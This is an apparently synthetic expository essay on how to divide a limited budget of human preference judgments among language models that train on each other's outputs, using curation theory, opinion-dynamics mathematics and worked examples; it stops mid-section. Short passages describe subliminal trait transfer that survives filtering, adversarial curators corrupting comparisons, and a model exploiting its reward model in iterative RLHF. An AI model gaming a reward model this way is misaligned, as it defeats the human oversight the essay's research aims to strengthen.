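# Where to spend scarce human oversight in a network of models that distill from each other

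## The allocation problem and a four-model example

Developers build a language model by training a neural network on a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. People once wrote almost all of the material for both stages, but a growing share now comes from other models. If behaviour passes from one model to the next through training data, a human correction to one model may also reach models that nobody corrected. Anyone with a limited supply of human judgments therefore has to decide which models should receive them.

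Distillation is the practice of training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term originally meant training the student to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the looser sense now in use, in which a stronger model's outputs serve as training data for a smaller one. The motive is usually to cut costs, since a large teacher is expensive to run and a student with far fewer parameters can come close to its performance on selected tasks, as Wu, Zhou and Su explain in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026).

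Curation means that people choose the outputs they prefer from a model, and the chosen outputs enter training data. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows the user several images for each request, and the company uses the record of which one the user picked to train its models further. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, describe such choices with the generalized Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula. A person sees K outputs and picks output o with probability e^r(o) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs, where the reward r is a number for how much the person likes an output. The person doesn't always pick the best output, but picks better-liked ones more often. Those outputs therefore make up more of the next training set than they did of the model's raw output, and the next version of the model shifts towards them.

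### What a human judgment costs

Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from an AI model costs less than one cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) derive a similar figure for human samples from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each. They use the lower figure, which covers only labour. Their synthetic samples cost about 1.0 cent each to generate and label on a helpfulness task and 1.9 cents each on a summarization task. On helpfulness, one human sample therefore costs as much as about 130 synthetic ones, and $1,000 buys 769 human samples.

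Oversight is limited by the supply of annotators as well as by money. Lambert reports that the companies that organize them are short of supply, and that buyers have to book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and teams expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Judgments also seem to work best when people make them on outputs of the model being trained, or of a close relative, though Lambert concedes that the evidence for this is thin. If it holds, a developer cannot collect one pool of judgments and reuse it on every model, and so has to choose which models to collect judgments for.

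AI judgments cost around a hundredth as much as human ones, but by Lambert's rule of thumb they are more biased, though less noisy. Noise tends to average out over many labels. Bias does not, and one would expect it to pass down a chain of students trained on the result. Banerjee and colleagues give some support for using AI judgments instead of human ones, since at every budget where they trained on both kinds of data, the synthetic data did as well as the human data or better. But they scored the results with an AI judge, which they had checked against two human annotators on only 50 comparisons per task.

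### How a judgment on one model reaches another

When people curate a teacher and a developer then distills a student from it, the student's training data contains more of what people preferred in the teacher, even though nobody has looked at the student's outputs. Zhang and colleagues include this effect in their account of two models that retrain in rounds. Each model's training data mixes real data, raw synthetic data and curated synthetic data, and a separate parameter sets the fraction of the synthetic data that comes from the other model. Curating one model can therefore change the other, though not always in the direction people wanted.

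There is direct evidence that traits pass from teacher to student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes "subliminal learning", an effect Cloud and colleagues discovered in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any completion that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student on the rest. A control student trains on sequences from a copy of the model without the instruction. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the student in the original work came to prefer owls even after filtering, but not when teacher and student descended from different base models.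 So a developer cannot assume that filtering the text of the training data will stop a trait from passing to the student, at least within one family of models.

A model network maps these dependencies. Wu and colleagues draw it as a directed graph in which each node is a model, and a link runs from one model to another when the second trains on the first one's outputs. A source of human data is also a node, but it has no incoming links because nothing retrains it. We can add a weight to each link, where w_ij is the share of model i's training data that comes from model j. If h_i is the share that comes from people, all the shares for one model add up to 1. Some developers already choose weights of this kind. In the multi-teacher distillation that Lambert describes, each teacher gets a contribution weight, and the weights for a given prompt sum to 1.

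The curation budget is the total number of human preference judgments available across all the models. The allocation problem is to decide which models in a network people should judge, given that budget. No published study appears to solve it for many models, though Zhang and colleagues study the case of two. The closest existing mathematics comes from research on how opinions spread among people. Applying it to language models is an inference that still needs testing on a real network.

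### A linear model of the network

In *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks* (Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2013), each person has a fixed internal opinion and an expressed opinion that can change. The expressed opinion is a weighted average of the internal one and the opinions their neighbours express. A campaigner can hold k people's expressed opinions at 1, the most favourable value, to make the overall opinion as high as possible. *Shifting Opinions in a Social Network Through Leader Selection* (Yi, Castiglia and Patterson, 2019) adds an opposing party. Each side has leaders whose opinions are fixed, at 1 for the campaigner's and 0 for the opponent's, and everyone else's opinion moves towards a weighted average of the opinions of the people they follow.

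Put models in place of people, human text in place of the leaders at 0, and curated models in place of the leaders at 1. The result is one equation for each model:

x_i = (sum over j of w_ij × x_j) + h_i × 0

Here x_i measures how strongly model i shows some trait that people want. A model that learned from ordinary human text alone has x = 0, and a fully curated model has x = 1. The last term is always zero, but the equation includes it because the human share still dilutes what model i learns from other models. An anchored model is one that people hold at x = 1 by steady curation while the others retrain, so the equation does not apply to it.

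*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) gives the best grounds for treating training as averaging. It proves that, for linear regression, each model's expected parameters after any number of rounds are a linear combination of the estimates from the original human datasets. Vu and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, OPT-350m, on science and arithmetic questions and let them train partly on each other's outputs for 15 generations. One model's loss (its prediction error) on another's task was about 3 without this exchange and about 2 with it, which matched the model that specialised in that task. They conclude that a linear system captures the range of behaviour they saw. The result is encouraging, but the models are tiny by current standards, and loss on quiz questions is quite different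 from a human preference.

Using data shares as the weights also has some support. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a language model whose training data contained a constant fraction of synthetic text stayed worse than one trained only on real text, and the gap was widest at large fractions. The teacher's influence therefore persisted at a constant share and grew with the share, but the experiment does not establish that it grows in exact proportion, which the equation assumes.

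If every model retrains repeatedly, the values settle at a stable point, where further rounds change nothing. *Maximizing Influence of Leaders in Social Networks* (2021) gives the same rule in discrete rounds, with each follower taking the weighted average of its neighbours' last values. In the linear model, a unique stable point exists as long as every model that is free to change has a route back, through its sources and their sources, to human text or an anchored model. Zhang and colleagues assume much less about how training works, so they need a stronger condition, that the share of real data in both models exceeds some threshold.

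A random walk makes it possible to work out the stable point by hand in small cases. The walk starts at model i and moves backwards along the training links. At each step, it moves to one of the current model's data sources, chosen at random with probability equal to that source's share. It stops when it reaches human text or an anchored model. Then x_i is the probability that the walk stops at an anchored model, because each step splits the probability among sources exactly as the equation splits the trait. Gionis and colleagues use this equivalence under the name absorbing random walks, and *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) contains a proof for networks in which some people never change their minds. In matrix form, x = (I − W)⁻¹a, where W holds the weights among the models free to change and a lists each one's direct share from anchored models.

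Two consequences follow from that proof. The end state doesn't depend on the starting values of the models that are free to change, however badly they behaved at first. And if everyone who never changes holds the same opinion, the whole connected network ends up with that opinion. Without human text in the mix, a single anchored model would therefore eventually bring every model downstream to 1, so placement matters only because of the human text.

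### The four models

The example is an invented network of four models. T is a large teacher that learns mostly from people and a little from A's text. A and B both learn partly from T, and B also learns from A. D learns almost entirely from B.

| Model | Human text | From T | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 90% | – | 10% | – |
| A | 40% | 60% | – | – |
| B | 40% | 30% | 30% | – |
| D | 20% | – | – | 80% |

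Now anchor T, so that its value is 1, and work downwards:

- A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
- B = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48
- D = 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.384, or about 0.38

The walk gives the same numbers and also shows the routes by which T affects each model. A walk from D can reach T through B alone, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or through B and then A, with probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144. Together, these put D 38% of the way to the curated behaviour, with more than a third of that effect passing through A, even though D receives no text from T and never trains on A's outputs.

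The values take three rounds to settle. If A, B and D all start at 0 and retrain together, the first round raises A to 0.60 and B to 0.30 but leaves D at 0. In the second round, B reaches 0.48 and D reaches 0.24. In the third, D reaches its final value of 0.384. Someone who measured D after one round would wrongly conclude that curating T had no effect on it.

The 10% link from A back to T has no effect here because an anchored T does not respond to its training mix, but it matters once T is free to change. The table assumes the shares are known. Outsiders can often only guess at them, and wrong guesses can change which model looks best.

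### Three goals

Deciding where to spend the judgments requires a goal for them. Zhang and colleagues measure a model's alignment by the average reward its outputs earn under a stated human preference. In the linear model, x can stand in for this score if we assume the score rises in step with the trait. A network has one score per model, and we can summarize these scores in a single number in several ways. The obvious choice is the average over all models. Another is the lowest score, which makes sense where a single badly behaved model could do serious damage. A third option weights each model's score by how much people use the model.

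These can disagree completely, even in a network of three models with one anchor to place. Suppose P trains on 50% output from Q and 50% human text, Q on 10% output from P and 90% human text, and R on 90% output from P and 10% human text. R handles 90% of all use, and P and Q handle 5% each.

| Anchored model | Scores of P, Q, R | Average | Worst | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 0.10, 0.90 | **0.67** | 0.10 | 0.87 |
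| Q | 0.50, 1, 0.45 | 0.65 | **0.45** | 0.48 |
| R | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0 | **0.90** |

The best model to anchor is different for each goal. Anchoring P raises the average because R learns heavily from P, but Q learns little from P and stays behind. Anchoring Q leaves no model far behind. No model learns from R, so R is the best choice only when the goal accounts for how much each model is used.

A published result on a related problem suggests that this does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of human feedback among people with different preferences when an AI simulator fills in the labels the budget doesn't cover. The objective is a weighted sum over people, with an exponent ρ that sets how much extra a gain counts when it goes to someone whose preferences the data represents badly. With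 ρ = 1 and equal weights, it is the plain average; unequal weights give priority to a chosen group. The paper proves that maximizing the plain average can leave one group arbitrarily badly off, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum requirement. Suitable weights can fix this. It also proves that when ρ is negative enough, the best allocation is the one that does most for the worst-off person, whatever the weights (provided that only one allocation does so). If models are weighted by use, those weights should therefore stop affecting the allocation once the concern for the worst model is strong enough.

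Their method for finding the best allocation is harder to apply to a model network. It chooses one label at a time, always the one with the largest estimated gain, and they prove that this is exactly optimal for the estimated objective. This works partly because, in their setting, a label from one person improves only that person's data. In a model network, a judgment about one model also affects others, and the value of anchoring one model depends on which others people have already anchored.

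### What the model leaves out

The equation tracks one trait, but a real model has many. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) surveys extensions of the standard theory in which each person holds opinions on several topics, and each topic evolves independently by the same averaging rule. Likewise, one could run the four-model calculation once per trait. But independence looks doubtful for language models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that distillation often raises related traits along with the teacher's own, and that the course of training is consistent with competition between traits. People who curate T for politeness might also get more flattery in D, which the equation would not predict.

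Because the linear model averages, it also can't represent a student that shows more of a trait than its strongest source. Yet according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a student can exaggerate its teacher's social biases, and each round of training on synthetic data compounds the effect. If every link in the example passed on 1.2 times the trait, then with T anchored, A would be 0.72, B would be 0.62, and D would be 0.59 instead of 0.38. If every link passed on only 0.8 times the trait, D would fall to 0.23. Which of these is closer to the truth is unknown; *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists the survival of traits over repeated distillation as future work. The error grows with distance from the anchor, so the figure for D is less reliable than the figure for A. Two links of equal weight may also pass on different amounts of a trait if only one of them joins models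 from the same family.

Anchoring is an idealization, because curation normally pulls a model towards the preferred behaviour without fixing it there. Yi and colleagues cover this case with leaders that are constantly pulled towards 1 but still influenced by their neighbours, and *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) treats the strength of such a pull as the variable to adjust. If curation supplied half of T's value and T's ordinary training mix supplied the other half, T would settle at about 0.52 and D at about 0.20.

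How many judgments that takes depends on the size of the training set, which the linear model leaves out because it counts every anchor as one. Lambert gives 52,000 prompts for Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset, and more than a million for the later Tülu 3. If curated outputs made up a twentieth of Alpaca and each took one judgment, people would have to make 2,600 judgments, which would cost about $3,400 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. The same share of a million-example set would take 50,000 judgments and cost $65,000. A widely copied teacher may well have a larger training set than its students, in which case the money for anchoring it could instead pay for anchoring many small students.

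## One model: what a budget of human judgments buys

The simplest model network has one node and one link, from the model back to itself. The model produces outputs, people pick the ones they prefer, a developer retrains the model on the picks, and the cycle repeats. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the outcome of this cycle in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, and later theory builds on their result. Earlier research had treated synthetic training data as a raw sample of a model's outputs, although people had already sorted through much of the synthetic material online.

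### How picking changes the model

Under the choice rule given earlier, a person who sees K outputs picks each one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. One round of picking and retraining then changes the probability of an output x as follows:

p_new(x) = p(x) × H(x)

H(x) is the average value of K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over K − 1 other outputs drawn from the model). The fraction is the chance that x wins a comparison, and it is multiplied by K because x could fill any of the K places. An output gains share when H(x) is above 1. Since H(x) cannot exceed K, pairwise choice at most doubles an output's share in a round, and a choice among four images, as Midjourney offers, at most quadruples it.

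Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if retraining reproduces the picked outputs perfectly, the average of e^r rises every round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. So the model improves fastest while its outputs differ a lot in quality. In the end it produces only the outputs with the highest reward, and outputs that tie for best keep their original proportions. Curation can't introduce an output that the model never produced.

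They also connect the process to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for drifting from its starting point. When K is very large, t rounds of curation have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each further round amounts to weakening the penalty.

### An example with two outputs

Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways, and people who see one answer of each kind pick the better one 75% of the time. Let p be the share of better answers. A random pair contains two better answers with probability p² and one of each kind with probability 2p(1 − p), so after one round:

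p_new = p² + 0.75 × 2p(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)/2

Starting from 0.50, the share rises to 0.625, then 0.742, then 0.838, and each gain is smaller than the last. A model that rarely gives the better answer follows a different path:

| Round | Share of better answers | Gain in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | – |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
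| 10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The gain from each round grows until the share of wanted behaviour reaches about a half and then shrinks, which affects whether to concentrate a budget or spread it. Suppose two unconnected models both start at 0.05 and every round uses the same amount of the budget. With eight rounds, putting them all into one model gives an average share of 0.36, while four rounds each gives only 0.22. With sixteen rounds, concentrating gives 0.52 and spreading gives 0.66. If both models start at 0.50, spreading gives the higher average at any budget. So concentrating works better when the wanted behaviour is rare and the budget is small. This is a problem for the usual methods of choosing among many models, which rely on diminishing returns.

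The formula assumes an unlimited number of picks per round. With n picks, the expected share in the first training set is still 0.625, with a standard error of √(0.625 × 0.375/n), which is 0.048 for 100 picks and 0.015 for 1,000. Beyond a few hundred picks, extra judgments in the same round mostly reduce noise, while a second round moves the model another 12 points. A real model needs more picks because it has far more than two kinds of output. In their main image experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept 2,500 images a round for ten rounds, using a classifier in place of people. At $1.30 each, human picks would have cost $32,500.

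Showing the judge more outputs also gets more from each judgment, though it gives the judge more to read. With four answers on screen, the first round raises the share from 0.50 to 0.69, but no number of answers would raise it past 0.75.

### What happens to variety

The process that raises the reward also removes outputs that score lower. Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class. This reward favours no class explicitly, yet the proportions of the classes grew steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. People who choose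 pictures only for clarity might likewise remove whole subjects without meaning to.

A similar loss can occur when a developer selects outputs by comparing them with real data. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider organisations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their records, so each sees only part of the real data. Selection then discards rare, realistic outputs that are missing from the local records. They prove that this speeds up model collapse, and they reduce the damage by building a shared reference from several organisations without exchanging the raw data.

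Mixing in human data at every round limits the loss. If h is the human share, the update becomes:

p_new(x) = h × p_human(x) + (1 − h) × p(x) × H(x)

In the two-answer example, suppose human text contains the better answer half the time. While people keep judging, the better answer's share settles at 0.62 when half the training data is human, 0.81 when a fifth is, and 0.90 when a tenth is. If they stop, the share falls back towards 0.50, and with a fifth human data its distance from 0.50 shrinks by a fifth each round. A budget of judgments therefore keeps the share up only while the judging continues. Ferbach and colleagues saw the same compromise on CIFAR-10 with two-thirds real data, where the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

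Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the model settles at a single stable point, whatever its starting state, if the human share of the data exceeds (K − 1)/K for a choice among K answers. The threshold is one half for a choice between two answers and three quarters for a choice among four. They leave open what happens below it. The two-answer example settles with any positive human share, so the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

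Human data also protects against errors in the judgments. Zhao and colleagues show that without it, a tiny error in the reward can send the model to an end state that has no outputs in common with the correct one, provided some outputs are nearly as good as the best. This is because the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, and a tiny error can change which outputs those are. With pairwise choice and 80% human data, their bound implies that reward errors of up to 0.1 can shift at most 1.7% of the model's probability. For comparison, the reward gap in the two-answer example is 1.1.

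Developers who can't pay for people to judge every training example often train a reward model on a smaller set of human judgments and use it to score the rest. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what happens when the developer keeps retraining that reward model on the main model's outputs. The main model learns to produce poor outputs that the reward model scores highly, and the resulting feedback reinforces the errors. Standard training ignores how the main model's outputs change the reward model that will later score it. Adding a term for that influence prevented the problem in their tests, which included a language model with about one billion parameters.

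### What a fixed budget bought in practice

Banerjee and colleagues measured what different sums buy when a developer trains a model once on preference data. They trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), each on human or synthetic preferences. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then went through direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both kinds of data, plus $13,000 for human data alone. They scored each model by its win rate, which is how often an AI judge preferred the model's response to a reference response over 2,048 test prompts.

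Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness even fell, from 0.876 to 0.794, when the budget reached $1,000. This is likely because a single small model wrote all the synthetic examples and a single judge labelled them, so later examples added little new information.

Human data started slowly. At budgets up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by annotators who followed written guidelines, stayed close to where they began. At $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never caught up. Qwen's results on that task show how badly a small purchase can go:

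| Human samples | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

If thirteen models all responded like this one and each needed its own judgments, giving every model $1,000 would lower all of them to 0.28. Giving one model all $13,000 would raise it to 0.52 and leave the others at 0.41, for an average of 0.42. The case for concentrating is stronger here than in the two-answer example, where a small budget was only inefficient. The causes probably differ. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a small training set damages a skill Qwen already had. The other two models had almost no summarization skill to lose, and their performance barely changed until the budget reached $13,000.

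Splitting the money between human and synthetic data didn't help either. When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, Llama's win rate on summarization was between 0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for the best synthetic run. The source of the human data also mattered. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores pushed all three models below their untrained level on helpfulness, and cleaning the dataset didn't fix the problem.

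These results come from small models, including the one that wrote the synthetic data. A stronger generator could raise the best performance achievable with synthetic data, which would further weaken the case for buying human judgments in bulk. But a win rate from an AI judge can't reveal faults that AI judges overlook, and those faults are a main reason for wanting human oversight.

### Curators who disagree

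The two-answer example assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Zhao and colleagues relax this by adding a random bonus or penalty to each output a person sees. If this noise is equally likely to favour any output, it averages out, and without human data the model still ends up with whatever the population likes best. Lasting differences in taste are harder to handle.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies two curators who act in turn. The model's owner picks outputs and retrains the model on them, then the public picks from what the new model produces, and those picks join the dataset for the next round. If the two have the same favourites, the model converges on them and loses everything else. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If there is no overlap, then by the paper's theorem the owner's favourites survive and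 the public only decides which of them remain.

The owner's advantage seems to depend on how the model combines the two steps. If every output had to pass both choices in each round, and each curator chose from a very large pool, the output's probability would be multiplied by e^r for the owner's reward and again for the public's. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so neither side would have an advantage, and the outputs with the highest total reward would come to dominate. The paper's language-model experiment doesn't settle the matter. Its two curators wanted responses of different lengths, and the average length ended up at around four words. That fits the theorem if the owner wanted three or four words, as in the results section, but not if the owner wanted one to three, as in the setup.

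The paper's main result is an impossibility theorem. When the two curators have different favourites, no process of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage:** outputs that only one curator favours keep some lasting share.
- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the two curators' preferences leaves the end state unchanged.
- **Independence from the start:** the end state is the same whatever the model produced at first.

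Coverage fails in both of the paper's cases of disagreement, but a different procedure can restore it. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), one curator is drawn at random for each pick and chooses alone. Curators of the first type make a share q of the picks and those of the second type make the rest. If the two types want very different things and choose from large pools, the model's outputs end up divided between their favourites in proportions close to q and 1 − q. The weighted Nash bargaining solution, a rule from economics for dividing the gains from an agreement, gives the same split. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the mix of outputs within each type's favourites can still depend on the starting model.

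The large pools are essential. Return to the two answers, and let a share q of curators prefer answer A while the rest prefer B, with each group picking its favourite 75% of the time. Under pairwise choice:

p_new = p + (2q − 1) × p(1 − p)/2

Even a 51% majority eventually accounts for all the outputs. With very large pools, a 60% majority settles at 70% of the outputs, but a majority of 75% or more still ends up with all of them. If each group always picks its own favourite when it sees one, a minority survives only if it makes more than 1/K of the picks, because its share of the outputs can grow at most K-fold when one of its members picks.

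The experiments also suggest that a second preference must account for a minimum share of the picks to preserve much variety. On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is 0 when all images belong to one class and about 2.3 when ten classes are equally common. With a single preference, entropy ended at 0.03. With a second preference, it ended at 0.04 when that preference accounted for 30% of the picks, 0.79 at 40%, and 1.10 at an even split. Five equal preferences gave 1.69, and the images also improved on a standard measure of quality. A developer who devotes a third of the budget to annotators with a minority view may therefore gain almost no variety.

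### Judgments that drift or mislead

People's preferences can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which users' tastes move a little towards whatever the model currently produces. Without human data, any output with a large enough early lead comes to dominate both what the model produces and what users prefer. An image model that started with about 10% airplanes reached more than 95% within 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and it converged on cats when they initially preferred cats. The earliest judgments have the most influence in such a loop, because later ones partly reflect the model's effect on people's tastes.

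With enough human data, the outcome no longer depends on the starting point. When 90% of the images in every round were real, both runs stayed close to an equal mix of classes. The formal guarantee covers only much smaller shares of synthetic data. It allows at most about 0.3% of the training set to be synthetic at a moderate sharpness of choice (τ = 1 in the paper's notation), and far less at the sharpness used in the experiment.

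Wei and colleagues also ask which human data to buy. They set a minimum share of 8% for each of four classes and assigned those classes high collection costs. A mix chosen by their method met all four minimums at a cost of about 44,000 units per round. Buying equal amounts of every class met them at 65,600 units but not at 41,000.

Some curators may want to do harm. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that sends people to make bad picks on a rival's platform. They prove that the model still improves if the bad curators' preferences correlate positively with those of genuine users, and that this guarantee no longer holds when the correlation is negative. In the two-answer example, if 20% of curators preferred the worse answer as strongly as the others preferred the better one, each gain would shrink by 40%, but the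 better answer would still win.

With more than two kinds of output, it matters which judgments are bad. Wei and Zhang corrupted 20% of the comparisons used to curate CIFAR-10 images. When they chose the comparisons at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of the classes users liked best. When they chose those that would do the most damage, the model came to produce mostly the classes users liked least. Adding real images pulled the model back towards the real mix of classes but not towards what users wanted. Screening out unusual judgments could help, but it may also remove the honest judgments of people with minority tastes.

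## Two models curated for different preferences

Honest curation of a single model raises the average reward, at least in theory. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. Extra curation of one model can lower the other model's alignment score, and in some systems it lowers the curated model's own score. Since additional human judgments can do harm, anyone dividing an oversight budget needs to know whether they will help or hurt each model, and by how much.

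### What each model trains on

As before, each model retrains on a mixture of real, raw synthetic and curated synthetic data. The cross-model fraction is the fraction of a model's synthetic data that comes from the other model, and it is the same for the raw and curated parts. The link weight from model 2 to model 1 is therefore model 1's synthetic share multiplied by its cross-model fraction. If half of model 1's data is synthetic and 40% of that half comes from model 2, the link weight is 0.2.

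The models can do different jobs. One might write captions for images while the other draws images from captions, so each one's outputs serve as the other's inputs. Each model has its own users and reward function. Its alignment score comes from a fixed set of test inputs, which may differ from its training inputs.

The two groups of users can want different things without anyone acting in bad faith. Zhang and colleagues mention training pipelines in which one model favours helpfulness and another harmlessness. They also mention news organisations whose audiences have different politics and whose AI-assisted articles end up in later models' training data.

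### When retraining settles

The long-run effect of curation is meaningful only if retraining converges. Zhang and colleagues guarantee convergence only when the share of real data exceeds a threshold, which can be very high. For two models that retrain simultaneously, the threshold is 90% if people choose between two outputs and every other constant in the proof equals 1. For one model, also with a choice between two outputs, Zhao and colleagues need only 50%.

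A second condition measures sensitivity directly. For each model, let r be an upper limit on how far its next version moves for each unit of change in the current pair of models. It equals Lε/γ, where ε is how far the training data shifts when the models change, L is how strongly the training gradient responds to that shift, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining settles if κ is below 1, where κ is the largest of three numbers:

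κ = max[ (r₂ + 2r₁)/(1 − r₁), (r₁ + 2r₂)/(1 − r₂), r₁ + r₂ ]

The distance to the stable point then shrinks by at least the factor κ in every round. The first two numbers are needed to cover rounds in which the order of retraining changes, and the third is enough when both models always retrain simultaneously. For two equally sensitive models, r must be below 1/4, or below 1/2 if they always retrain simultaneously. More real data lowers ε and therefore r.

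### Self-influence and cross-influence

Suppose people add curated data to model 1 and change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting change in model 1's own score self-influence and the change in model 2's score cross-influence. For a small increase in λ, the curated share of model 1's data, the changes per unit of λ are:

self-influence = g₁ · S₁d / (1 − λ)

cross-influence = g₂ · S₂Cd / (1 − λ)

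Here d is the direction in which model 1's parameters would move if it trained on the curated data alone. The cross-model influence matrix C converts this push on model 1 into the push that reaches model 2 through its training data. The sensitivity matrices S₁ and S₂ convert a push into the final movement of each model's stable point, including any effect that returns through the other model. The vectors g₁ and g₂ are the directions that raise each model's score fastest. The dot product is positive when a model moves towards a higher score and negative when it moves away from one. Dividing by 1 − λ accounts for dilution, because each added example reduces the share of all the other data.

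The derivation starts from the fact that each model's average training gradient is zero at a stable point. When λ changes a little, both models' parameters must shift until both gradients are zero again, which gives two linear equations. If J₁₂ is the rate at which model 1's gradient changes with model 2's parameters, and so on for the other pairs, the solution contains:

S₁ = (J₁₁ − J₁₂J₂₂⁻¹J₂₁)⁻¹ and C = −J₂₁J₁₁⁻¹

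The product inside the first bracket represents the loop from model 1 through model 2 and back. If neither model trains on the other's outputs, that product and C are both zero, and S₁ is the inverse of J₁₁.

Someone who examined model 1 alone would compare d with g₁. The cosine of the angle between them, ρ, is 1 when curation pushes straight towards a higher score and 0 when it pushes at a right angle to that direction. Curation can backfire when ρ is negative, for instance because much of the curated data comes from a model with opposite preferences. It can also backfire when ρ is positive, if S₁ turns the push towards a lower score.

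Zhang and colleagues prove that extra curation raises model 1's score whenever ρ exceeds 1/√(1 + m²τ²). Here m is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of S₁, and 1/τ is an upper limit on how much S₁ can stretch any push. Since mτ can't exceed 1, the guarantee never covers angles above 45 degrees.

Even in a single model, S₁ can turn a push if the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and the paper's guarantee for one model assumes that ρ is close to 1. A second model adds another way for the push to change direction.

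### A helpful push with a harmful result

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a text model that captions images and an image model that draws from captions. Two numbers describe each model. Write θ for the text model's pair and φ for the image model's:

θ = φ + λa and φ = Wθ

The curated direction is a = (1, −1), and W = (1/7) [[−9, 6], [6, 3]]. The text model's score is its first number. Curation looks helpful because a raises that number directly and ρ is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

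Substituting the second equation into the first gives θ = Wθ + λa, so S₁ = (I − W)⁻¹ = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 4]]. Multiplying S₁ by a gives (1 − 1.5, 1.5 − 4) = (−0.5, −2.5). Each unit of curation therefore lowers the score at the stable point by half a unit. For this S₁, the guarantee above requires a ρ of about 0.997, or an angle of less than 5 degrees.

In this example, however, repeated retraining would never reach the stable point. If the two models retrain in turn, each full round multiplies the distance from that point by W. The eigenvalues of W, the factors by which it stretches certain directions, solve x² + (6/7)x − 9/7 = 0 and are about 0.78 and −1.64. An error along the second direction changes sign and grows by 64% every round. Simultaneous retraining would slow the growth to about 28% a round but not stop it. The example also fails the paper's convergence condition, since κ is at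 least 2.64.

Slower retraining could stabilize the system. If the text model moved only halfway towards its new target each round, the factor of −1.64 would become −0.32, and the system would settle at a score of −0.5 per unit of curation. But the paper's update rule has each model fully minimize its loss every round.

### A version that settles

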